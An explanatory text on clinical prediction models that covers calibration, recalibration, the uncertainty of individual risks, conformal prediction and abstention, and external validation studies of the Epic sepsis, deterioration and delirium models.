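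Calibration in this sense doesn't apply to a score that isn't a probability, such as the Epic sepsis model's, but a hospital can still plot the share of patients who had the event at each score.

### How miscalibration moves patients across a threshold

If staff act when the predicted risk is 15% or higher, they will act on all 500 patients with a predicted 20%, though their true risk of 10% does not justify it. The net benefit is −0.059 per patient, which is worse than the 0 from acting on none of them. With a threshold of 8% or 25%, the error makes no difference, because 10% and 20% are both above 8% and both below 25%. Miscalibration changes decisions only for patients whose predicted and true risks lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

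Miscalibration can affect the treatment of many patients. *Calibration* describes a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million people. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. A doctor who chose NICE Framingham for its higher AUC would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment at the usual 20% threshold, compared with 110 using QRISK2-2011.

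### Recalibration

A hospital can often correct the risks without rebuilding the model. In logistic recalibration, a statistician takes local patients whose outcomes are known and fits a second, very small model:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

Here p is the original risk and p′ is the corrected risk. If b is fixed at 1, a is the calibration intercept. If a and b are estimated together, b is the calibration slope, but a usually differs from the published intercept, so putting both published figures into the formula will usually give the wrong corrected risk.

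With a = −0.81 and b = 1, the formula turns a predicted 20% into 10%, as halving every risk would. The two corrections differ at higher risks, where a predicted 60% becomes 40% by the formula but 30% by halving. Only data from patients with high scores can show which is closer to the truth. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order and cannot improve the AUC. A hospital that alerts on the highest-scoring 5% of patients would therefore page staff about the same people as before, while one that alerts at a 10% risk might page them about a very different number of patients.

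Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on data from 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. The O:E ratio was 1.23, which may sound tolerable. But the intercept was 0.81, enough to turn a predicted 10% into about 20%, and 10% is the threshold that doctors often use for ADNEX. The results at that threshold were:

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
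| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 64% | 42% |
| PPV | 72% | 61% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Most of these figures make the recalibrated model look worse. The percentages imply that recalibration put about 118 more women above the threshold, 13 of whom had cancer. That is 11%, just over the 10% at which operating is worthwhile, so the extra operations were narrowly justified. Accuracy fell by ten points because it counts every error equally. The recalibrated model's figures are probably slightly too good, because they come from the same women whose outcomes were used to estimate a and b.

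Recalibration needs a good deal of local data. *Calibration* mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, which means about 4,000 patients if 5% have the event. The recalibration also goes out of date as patients, referrals and treatments change. Before recalibrating, a hospital should find out why the predicted risks are wrong. If a laboratory feed has stopped working, adjusting a and b will make the average risk look right without fixing the feed.

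Good calibration after a model enters use does not prove that the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients through a self-fulfilling prophecy and still be well calibrated. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients may die, and the predictions will seem accurate. Conversely, a useful alert can make a model appear to overestimate risk, because staff prevent some of the deteriorations it predicted.

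### Why one summary number can mislead

Developers sometimes reduce the curve to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is the best value. To calculate it, they sort patients into groups by predicted risk, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed event rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Most patients on a hospital ward are at low risk, so they dominate the expected calibration error (ECE), which is an average over all patients. For example, if 950 patients have a predicted risk of 2% and 2% of them have the event, while another 50 have a predicted risk of 60% and 30% of them have it, the ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. This looks excellent, even though the model predicts twice the observed risk for the patients it is likely to flag to staff.

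The ECE also ignores the direction of errors, so overestimating everyone's risk by five percentage points gives the same score as underestimating it by five. The score also depends on how patients are grouped. If patients with a predicted risk of 5% really have a 15% risk, and an equal number with a predicted risk of 35% really have a 25% risk, putting them all in one group gives an error of zero. A model that gives every patient the ward's average risk is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but it is useless for telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

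The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older summary of calibration, produces a p-value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it can miss serious miscalibration in a small study and detect a trivial amount in a huge one, and because the p-value does not give the size or direction of the error.

Their guidance appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. It compares 32 measures and recommends that every evaluation report four items:

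- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event

The guidance includes a test of whether a measure is "proper", meaning that, on average, incorrect risk estimates cannot score better than the correct risks. Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) fail this test at most clinically sensible thresholds, as the ADNEX example illustrates. The preprint allows researchers to report sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with NPV, as descriptive measures alongside the four main items.

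The PPV can still be useful to a nurse responding to an alert, because someone else has already chosen the model and the threshold. The guidance is mainly for people deciding whether a model is good, and choosing the one with the highest PPV can mislead them. If the nurse's software displays percentages, a calibration plot from her own hospital is better evidence than the PPV.

### From a group to one patient

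Patients with the same well-calibrated prediction of 20% may have different risks. Half could have a 10% risk and half a 30% risk because of a factor that the model leaves out. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" for predictions that are right for every combination of inputs, and they consider it practically unachievable.

A deeper difficulty is defining one patient's "true" risk. A 70-year-old man with pneumonia belongs to many groups, such as 70-year-old men, people with pneumonia, and various narrower groups, each with its own event rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* concludes from this that truly individual risks do not exist, and that a prediction is always the event rate in some group. Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*,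 likewise argue that perfect prediction for individuals will fail, partly because it assumes that such risks exist. In practice, a clinician can take "this patient's risk" to mean the event rate among patients with the same recorded inputs. That rate exists, but a model can only estimate it.

A prediction for a single patient is uncertain in two ways. Even if an enormous study had shown that exactly 20% of patients like this one have the event, the doctor would not know whether this patient will be among them. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the 20% itself, and more or better information can reduce it.

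Two invented patients, Mrs Ames and Mr Bell, both have a predicted risk of 20%, with uncertainty intervals of 17–23% for Mrs Ames and 5–45% for Mr Bell. On the available evidence, each has a one-in-five chance of the event, and chance plays the same part in whether it happens. Mr Bell's interval is wider because his estimate is based on few patients like him, whereas Mrs Ames's is based on many like her.

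Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, propose a measure that makes this concrete. The effective sample size is the number of patients with the same inputs whose average outcome would be as uncertain as the prediction. For a risk p whose estimate has variance V, it is

N* = p(1 − p) / V

Mrs Ames's predicted risk is about as precise as an estimate from 680 similar patients, but Mr Bell's 20% is only about as precise as an estimate from 15 similar patients, 3 of whom had the event. A doctor who would hesitate to generalize from 15 of her own patients has reason to be just as careful with Mr Bell's prediction.

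### Where doubt about the risk comes from

Small samples are the best-understood cause of uncertainty in a single prediction. If the developers had sampled different patients, they would have estimated different weights and given Mr Bell a different risk. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* calls this estimation uncertainty. It shrinks as the sample grows, though slowly for patients with rare combinations of inputs.

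Developers also make many choices that the data do not settle, such as whether to use logistic regression or decision trees, and how to treat a measurement whose effect may not follow a straight line. Hospitals then differ in how they measure the inputs and in which patients they admit. In the paper's experiment with ovarian tumours, the researchers separated these causes by varying the modelling method (33 versions), the definitions of two measurements and the handling of missing data (6 versions), and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). This gave 594 ways of building the model, and repeating each on 100 random training samples produced the 59,400 models. For each of the 100 test patients, the researchers measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the predicted risks.

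| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average width, one modelling approach, different samples | 22 points | 4 points |
| Models that disagree with the majority at a 10% threshold | 6% | 1% |
| The same disagreement when methods, measurements and hospitals also vary | 12% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, sampling alone moved the average patient's predicted risk over a range of 4 percentage points. When everything varied, the average patient's range was 39 points, and one patient's was 99. The average AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so nobody would have suspected this variation from the usual performance figures.

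The 39-point figure depends on which alternatives the researchers chose to include and weights a model trained in Malmö the same as one trained in Leuven, so it is not an uncertainty interval for a particular model. Malignancy was also common (37% of the tumours), and rarer events would produce narrower ranges. But every model used the same six inputs, and using different inputs across models would probably have increased the disagreement. The larger training samples were synthetic, though the researchers repeated the experiment with real data at the smaller size.

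Missing inputs add uncertainty that staff can often reduce. Suppose a patient's 20% risk was calculated without a blood test, and that one in four such patients would have an abnormal result. If an abnormal result means a 50% risk and a normal one 10%, then 20% is the correct average (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%), but no patient will have a 20% risk once the result arrives. Many hospital models fill in a typical value for the missing test, and the software usually displays the score as if the test had been done.

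Patients unlike those in a model's training data are harder to recognize, because the software still produces a number that looks like any other. If the training data included few people with a transplant, for example, the model's prediction for one relies on patterns it learned from everyone else.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The most general way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap. The developers draw a random sample from their own dataset, the same size as the original, putting each patient back after drawing so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model from scratch on this sample and record its prediction for Mr Bell. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting estimates of his risk form the interval.

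In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show how sample size affects the uncertainty of a prediction. They built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 40,830 patients, then used the same method to build another from 500 patients, of whom 35 died. For one patient, the model built from 500 gave a risk of 24%, with a bootstrap interval of about 8–58%. The point estimate alone did not show that this model was too weak to guide that patient's treatment.

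The Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the model's weights are before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives a posterior distribution for the weights, and therefore for each patient's risk. The middle 95% of a patient's risk distribution is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the patient's risk if the prior and the form of the model are right. Riley and colleagues cite a model by Fanconi and colleagues that predicts whether cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its developers used the intervals to identify patients whose risk might lie on either side of a 20% threshold and who needed further information. The intervals were also wider for Black patients than for other ethnic groups, a weakness that average performance figures would not have shown.

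Both methods mostly capture estimation uncertainty. Repeating the model-building on samples from one hospital cannot show what would have happened with another hospital's patients. If the model is badly calibrated where it is used, the interval can be narrow and wrong. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't calculate these intervals, because it has neither the training data nor the 1,000 alternative models.

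A validation study can, however, put a confidence interval around its calibration curve. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a breast cancer model predicted a 20% risk of recurrence, but in the validation data the interval for the actual risk among patients with that prediction was about 25–45%. A doctor there should clearly no longer treat a prediction of 20% as a 20% risk. The interval applies to everyone with the same prediction, so it would be the same for Mrs Ames and Mr Bell.

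### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a range of risks. For a yes-or-no event, the result can be "event", "no event" or "either". *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends it to developers as a formal basis for deciding when software should defer to a clinician.

Suppose a hospital wants the model's answer to include the true outcome for 90% of patients. It takes 99 past patients who were not used to build the model and gives each an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. It then finds the 90th smallest score, which in this example is 0.7. For a new patient, the answer includes every outcome with an error score of 0.7 or less, meaning a predicted probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 20% risk of the event therefore gets the answer "no event", while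 one with a 45% risk gets "either".

The guarantee comes from ranking the 100 patients' error scores. If the new patient is a random draw from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the answer includes her true outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will give the answer "either" more often.

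But the 95% figure is an average over all patients, so it may not hold for a particular group. Among 1,000 patients, the method's predictions could include the true outcome for 98% of the 950 with common conditions and only 40% of the 50 with a rare one, and the overall figure would still be 95%. The problem is worse for rare events. If 5% of patients have the event, software that always predicted "no event" would be right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient who had the event.

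Developers can partly fix this by setting separate limits for patients with and without the event, or for different types of patient. But each group then needs enough past patients of its own, and there are too few for unfamiliar types of patient. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones, for example because the hospital has opened a transplant unit.

Conformal prediction sets also combine chance in the outcome with uncertainty about the patient's risk. The basic method uses only the point estimate of risk, so it would give Mrs Ames and Mr Bell the same set.

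### Models that decline to answer

Software can withhold a prediction when the uncertainty is too great, which statisticians call abstention. It might abstain when a patient's interval crosses the decision threshold, when a conformal answer is "either", or when the effective sample size is too small. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* suggests requiring an effective sample size of at least 10. This rule is lenient, because Mr Bell, with about 15, would still get a prediction.

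Abstaining can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have the event, and the model gives no score for 100 patients, 20 of whom have the event. If it flags 27 of the 30 scored patients who have the event, its developers can report a sensitivity of 90%, although it flagged only 54% of all 50. Honest developers would also report how many patients had no score and how many of those had the event.

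Staff also need to be able to see when the software has withheld a score. If a system only sends alerts, they cannot distinguish a patient the model could not assess from one at low risk, because neither triggers an alert. The patients without a score are likely to be those least like the training data, who may include people from minority groups and people with rare diseases.

There is little practical experience with showing clinicians the uncertainty of a single prediction. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use, being tested there or publicly available. They found only one whose developers had tested how an "unsure" answer affected decisions. The most common display was a probability alone, and only a handful of the tools gave an interval around the predicted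 value.

### Whether to show the interval

Riley and colleagues want developers to quantify the uncertainty of every model's predictions. They argue that an interval is more informative than a single number, helps hospitals and reviewers judge how strong the evidence behind a model is, and shows which groups of patients the model is unreliable for. It may also change a decision, or help a doctor answer a patient who asks how sure the doctor is. A member of their patient group recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and thought that knowing the interval might have led to different treatment.

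They do not recommend showing the uncertainty interval to every patient. A 30% risk of death is already hard to explain, because no one knows which 30 of every 100 patients will die, and an interval adds a second kind of uncertainty. The interval may also make patients anxious or reduce their trust. Its meaning also depends on the patient. In their example, a man has a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with an interval of 0.1–10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 with the same figures might want more tests. Some clinicians ask for uncertainty bands in interviews, but experiments are needed to test whether seeing them improves decisions.

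The theoretical objection is that the interval should not affect the choice. The expected gain from acting is p × B − (1 − p) × H, where p is the patient's risk and B and H are the benefit and harm that set the decision threshold. This gain is linear in p, so averaging it over every risk the patient might have gives the same result as using the average risk.

Suppose the decision threshold is 10%, so that B is 9 times H, and that Mr Bell's interval contains only two possibilities, a 5 in 8 chance that his risk is 5% and a 3 in 8 chance that it is 45%. His average risk is 20%. Acting loses 0.5 H if his risk is 5% and gains 3.5 H if it is 45%, so the average gain is (5/8 × (−0.5) + 3/8 × 3.5) H = 1.0 H, the same as for Mrs Ames at 20%. The doctor should therefore act for both patients, even though Mr Bell's risk is more likely than not to be below the threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest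 looking at how much of the uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. That proportion can show that more information would be useful, but it is a poor guide to whether to act without it.

The point estimate has to be the average of the uncertainty distribution, which the usual formula gives only approximately. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average of his uncertainty distribution is 4.7%, so he would decline it. The example is correct, but the change in his decision makes little difference because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold.

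The objection no longer holds once the doctor has a third option, such as repeating a measurement, ordering a test or waiting an hour. If a test could show which risk Mr Bell has, she would not act in the 5 cases out of 8 where acting does harm, for an average gain of 0.31 H. The test is worth doing if its discomfort and delay harm him less than that. It would be worth nothing for Mrs Ames, since every risk between 17% and 23% leads to the same decision. The interval also matters when the doctor has another estimate to weigh against the model's. If a specialist independently put both patients' risks at 8%, the doctor should move further from the model's figure for Mr Bell than for Mrs Ames.

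Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, apply the same reasoning to whole models. They accept that a single good estimate is the most practical basis for a bedside decision, but calculate how much benefit is lost because the estimate is uncertain. For a model of death after a heart attack, built from 1,000 patients and used at a 2% threshold, the expected gain in net benefit was 6 true positives per 10,000 patients, compared with 11 if the correct risks were known. This gap is a reason for developers to collect more data before a hospital adopts the model, however its predictions are displayed.

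A well-calibrated average risk is therefore enough for a fixed choice that someone must make now. Most hospital alerts, however, are meant to get someone to look at the patient and so gather more information. An interval could help staff decide whom to examine more closely or which missing test to order first. But it would change nothing for Mrs Ames or Mr Bell in the case of a two-minute check that the nurse would do at any risk above 2%.

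A stronger reason for caution is that the interval on the screen may be far too narrow. Estimation uncertainty is the easiest kind for developers to calculate, but in the ovarian tumour experiment it accounted for a range of only 4 percentage points, while the full range was 39. If the 17–23% for Mrs Ames reflects only the size of the training sample, it will make her doctor more confident than the evidence justifies. A display that shows an interval should therefore state which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

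## Validation studies of prediction models in use

A model's PPV, calibration and AUC depend on which patients the evaluators choose. Developers first test the model on their own patients, and the results tend to overstate how well it performs. Later studies can test it on patients more like those the clinician is treating.

| Level of validation | What evaluators do | What a clinician learns | What remains unknown |
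|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Test the model on patients from the same source as the training data | Whether the model learned a real pattern or just noise | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External | Test the finished model on patients from another place or period | Whether the pattern holds for those patients | Whether it holds at her hospital |
| Local | Do the same at the hospital that will use the model | Roughly how many alerts will be right and how many cases the model will miss | Whether old records match the live data |
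| Silent prospective | Run the model on current patients but hide the scores from staff | How it performs on live data before it affects care | What staff will do with the alerts |
| Trial of effect | Compare patients treated with and without the model, ideally at random | Whether patients do better | Whether another hospital would get the same result |

One study can cover several levels of validation. A hospital that runs a new model silently on its own wards, without showing clinicians the scores, validates it both locally and prospectively. Hiding the scores matters because an alert can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics. A common research definition of sepsis includes those orders, so evaluators may count a mistaken alert as correct.

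### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built its first sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It flagged 843 of the stays with sepsis and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33%. The PPV was only 12%, compared with a sepsis rate of about 7% across all stays.

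Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis at any time during the rest of the stay. If they had reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The two AUCs differed partly because each side defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that his team ignored scores produced after a clinician had intervened. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

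Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the threshold hypothetical and said it would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics and so might otherwise have been missed.

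The threshold argument is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered sensitivity below 33%, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The argument based on the 183 patients is stronger, since an alert is most useful when staff have not already noticed the problem, but these patients were only about one in 38 of those flagged.

Later studies showed that Michigan was not an outlier. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of version 1 and found an average AUC of 0.65. At nine hospitals in one network, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more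 cancer and more patients with several illnesses, which may be the hospitals that most want such a model.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The model was live, with a threshold of 6, and the alert interrupted staff who opened a flagged patient's record. It appeared in 7,183 visits. The results depend heavily on how long after an alert sepsis may occur and still make the alert correct:

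| | Sepsis within 6 hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 550 | 2,253 |
| False alerts | 6,633 | 4,930 |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The right-hand column has much better figures, but about half of its 2,253 correct alerts came after sepsis had begun. Overall, the median warning time was zero minutes. The NPV was 97.7%, slightly below the 98% for an alert that fired at random.

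### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It switched from logistic regression to decision trees and let hospitals retune the model on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retuned it and were using it for live alerts. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity. The share of patients flagged in the table below was calculated from the study's other figures.

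| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis among patients evaluated | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| NPV | 98% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Patients flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
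| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Scores above the threshold per case, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The same, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

This time the independent results broadly agreed with Epic's own tests, which had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The results also varied a great deal between hospitals. A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan's threshold but fall well short of Emory's, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

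The 60% sensitivity was also calculated without some patients. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice to discard those scores and exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. The excluded patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as cases without a usable warning, the model caught about 54% of sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

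Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. With the threshold again set for 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%. Some of the improvement may come from the retuning, and it is unclear from the study how version 2 would have performed without it. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood lactate test or cultures. In an earlier Michigan study, version 1 could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

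The alerts were live, so they could have influenced the orders that define sepsis in the data. Wong and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely because sepsis rates did not change with the switch to version 2, and all four systems had already been using version 1 alerts.

The study plots calibration for each site but gives no summary number. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports one for Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in New England. The researchers trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 local encounters and ran it silently on another 198,494. The expected calibration error was 0.05, meaning that predicted and observed risk differed by about 5 percentage points on average, which is more than the 2.9% of patients who had sepsis. The researchers describe the calibration as relatively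 poor. Even at the highest scores, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%.

The silent test also shows how much an overall AUC can depend on low-risk patients. The AUC for all patients was 0.89, but 68% of them had visited an emergency department and gone home. Among those admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75, so the overall AUC is too optimistic for the patients a ward nurse cares for. At a threshold of 9, which the researchers chose with a statistical rule, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all patients, and only 11% of those flagged had sepsis.

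Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to measure the model's performance locally, silence repeat alerts, and plan how staff will separate true alarms from false ones, for example with a quick nurse assessment or a team huddle. Patel and colleagues recommend running any such model silently first and monitoring it afterwards. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek gives one reason to keep monitoring. When the pandemic began, version 1's alerts at those hospitals jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

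### Why one model has two sets of figures

Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 silently at three hospitals near Boston, without retuning it, on 31,951 hospital stays. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and analysed the same stays in two ways:

| | Patient-level | Prediction-level |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

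The patient-level analysis used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The prediction-level analysis took each patient's highest score from the past two hours, once an hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

Two invented patients show how this changes the count. Mr Cole stays in hospital for five days without developing sepsis, and his score is above the threshold at 10 of his hourly checks. Mrs Dunn develops sepsis on her third day. Her score is above the threshold at three checks on the first day and at five in the eight hours before the sepsis begins.

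| | Patient-level | Prediction-level |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Cole | 1 false alert | 10 false alerts |
| Mrs Dunn | 1 true alert | 5 true and 3 false alerts |
| PPV | 1 of 2, or 50% | 5 of 18, or 28% |

Patient-level evaluation counts Mr Cole's 10 false alarms as one and ignores Mrs Dunn's three early ones. It can ignore hers only because the evaluator already knows when her sepsis began, which the nurse who had to respond on the first day didn't know.

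The timing of sepsis lowered the prediction-level PPV further. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, and nearly three-quarters of cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so later checks found few cases but still produced false alarms.

The AUC falls partly because the comparison is different. Half of the patients without sepsis had left within about five hours, while the median stay for those with sepsis was nearly seven days. Short stays give a score little time to rise, which makes the patient-level comparison easier. By the second day, most of the healthier patients have gone home, and the model has to pick out sepsis among people who are all fairly ill. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar pattern across locations. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

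Their prediction-level AUC for all locations together was 0.84, far above the 0.62 near Boston. Local training probably explains some of the difference. The method of calculation may explain more, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so correctly predicting that patients are at higher risk soon after arrival did not raise the average.

The prediction-level PPV is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives alerts one at a time and wants to know whether this patient is about to become septic. But the 24 false alerts per true one are hourly checks, not pages to her phone, and a hospital that silences repeats would send fewer. The patient-level PPV suits a different task, such as keeping a list of patients to watch for the rest of their stay. The most useful figure for the nurse would be a count of the pages her unit received and how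 many of them came before sepsis, early enough for her to act.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later alert that would have come just before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour silence, which led to far fewer alerts, but the proportion that were correct stayed low.

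Their results by age show that adjusting a PPV for prevalence alone can mislead. Near Boston, the patient-level PPV was lower in patients over 69 than in those under 34 (14% against 23%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%). This was because the model flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

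### Deterioration and delirium models

In validation studies, the Epic Deterioration Index has stayed closer to its originally reported performance than version 1 of the sepsis model has. Patel and colleagues combined seven studies with a total of 542,983 patients and found an average AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. The AUC varied between hospitals, ranging from 0.72 to 0.85 within a single network.

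In that network, most alerts were false even though the AUC was good. A threshold of 41 gave a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 6%. Raising it to 54 increased the PPV to 14% but reduced the sensitivity to 24%. The PPV was higher in a Michigan study of 392 patients with COVID-19 (74% at a threshold of 69), partly because about a quarter of those patients deteriorated. Patel and colleagues could not compare calibration because most of the studies did not report it.

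*Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that, unusually, was tested live at two hospitals. The model uses ordinary record data and words from doctors' and nurses' notes to score patients aged 60 and over outside intensive care each day. Specialist staff use the scores to decide whom to assess first with a standard bedside test for delirium.

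| | Testing on past patients | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 4,638 | 19,615 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 83% |
| Specificity | 76% | 90% |
| PPV | 14% | 19% |

Models rarely improve this much when they go live, and the way staff found delirium may explain part of the improvement. The live figures imply roughly 540 cases among the 19,615 admissions, close to the 519 that staff found in the 3,031 admissions they assessed during the same months. The evaluation therefore appears to have counted unassessed patients as not having delirium. Because staff prioritized patients with high scores, they could have missed delirium in patients with low scores, making the model look more sensitive than it was.

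The proportion of assessments that found delirium rose from 4.4% before the model was introduced to 17.2% afterwards. Staff had previously tried to assess every eligible patient once, so concentrating on high-risk patients would by itself raise the proportion. The number of cases found also rose, from 184 to 519 in periods of equal length, even though staff did fewer assessments. This suggests the model helped staff use their time well. However, the two periods were four years apart, and the later patients had more illnesses and stayed about twice as long.

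The same model later ran without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, a sister hospital. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, summarizes the results for 9,020 admissions there: an AUC of 0.91, a PPV of 25.9%, and a rise in the detection rate from 9.2% to 19.6%. This is encouraging evidence that the model can work at another hospital, at least within one health system, though the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes an intensive care model whose AUC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on outside data.

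### Effects on patients

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it reaches someone who does not already know about the problem, that person acts on it, and the action works. The benefit also has to outweigh the wasted time and unnecessary treatment that false alarms cause. Validation does not measure any of this, and few researchers go on to study it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of emergency department models measured what happened to care or patients after the model went into use.

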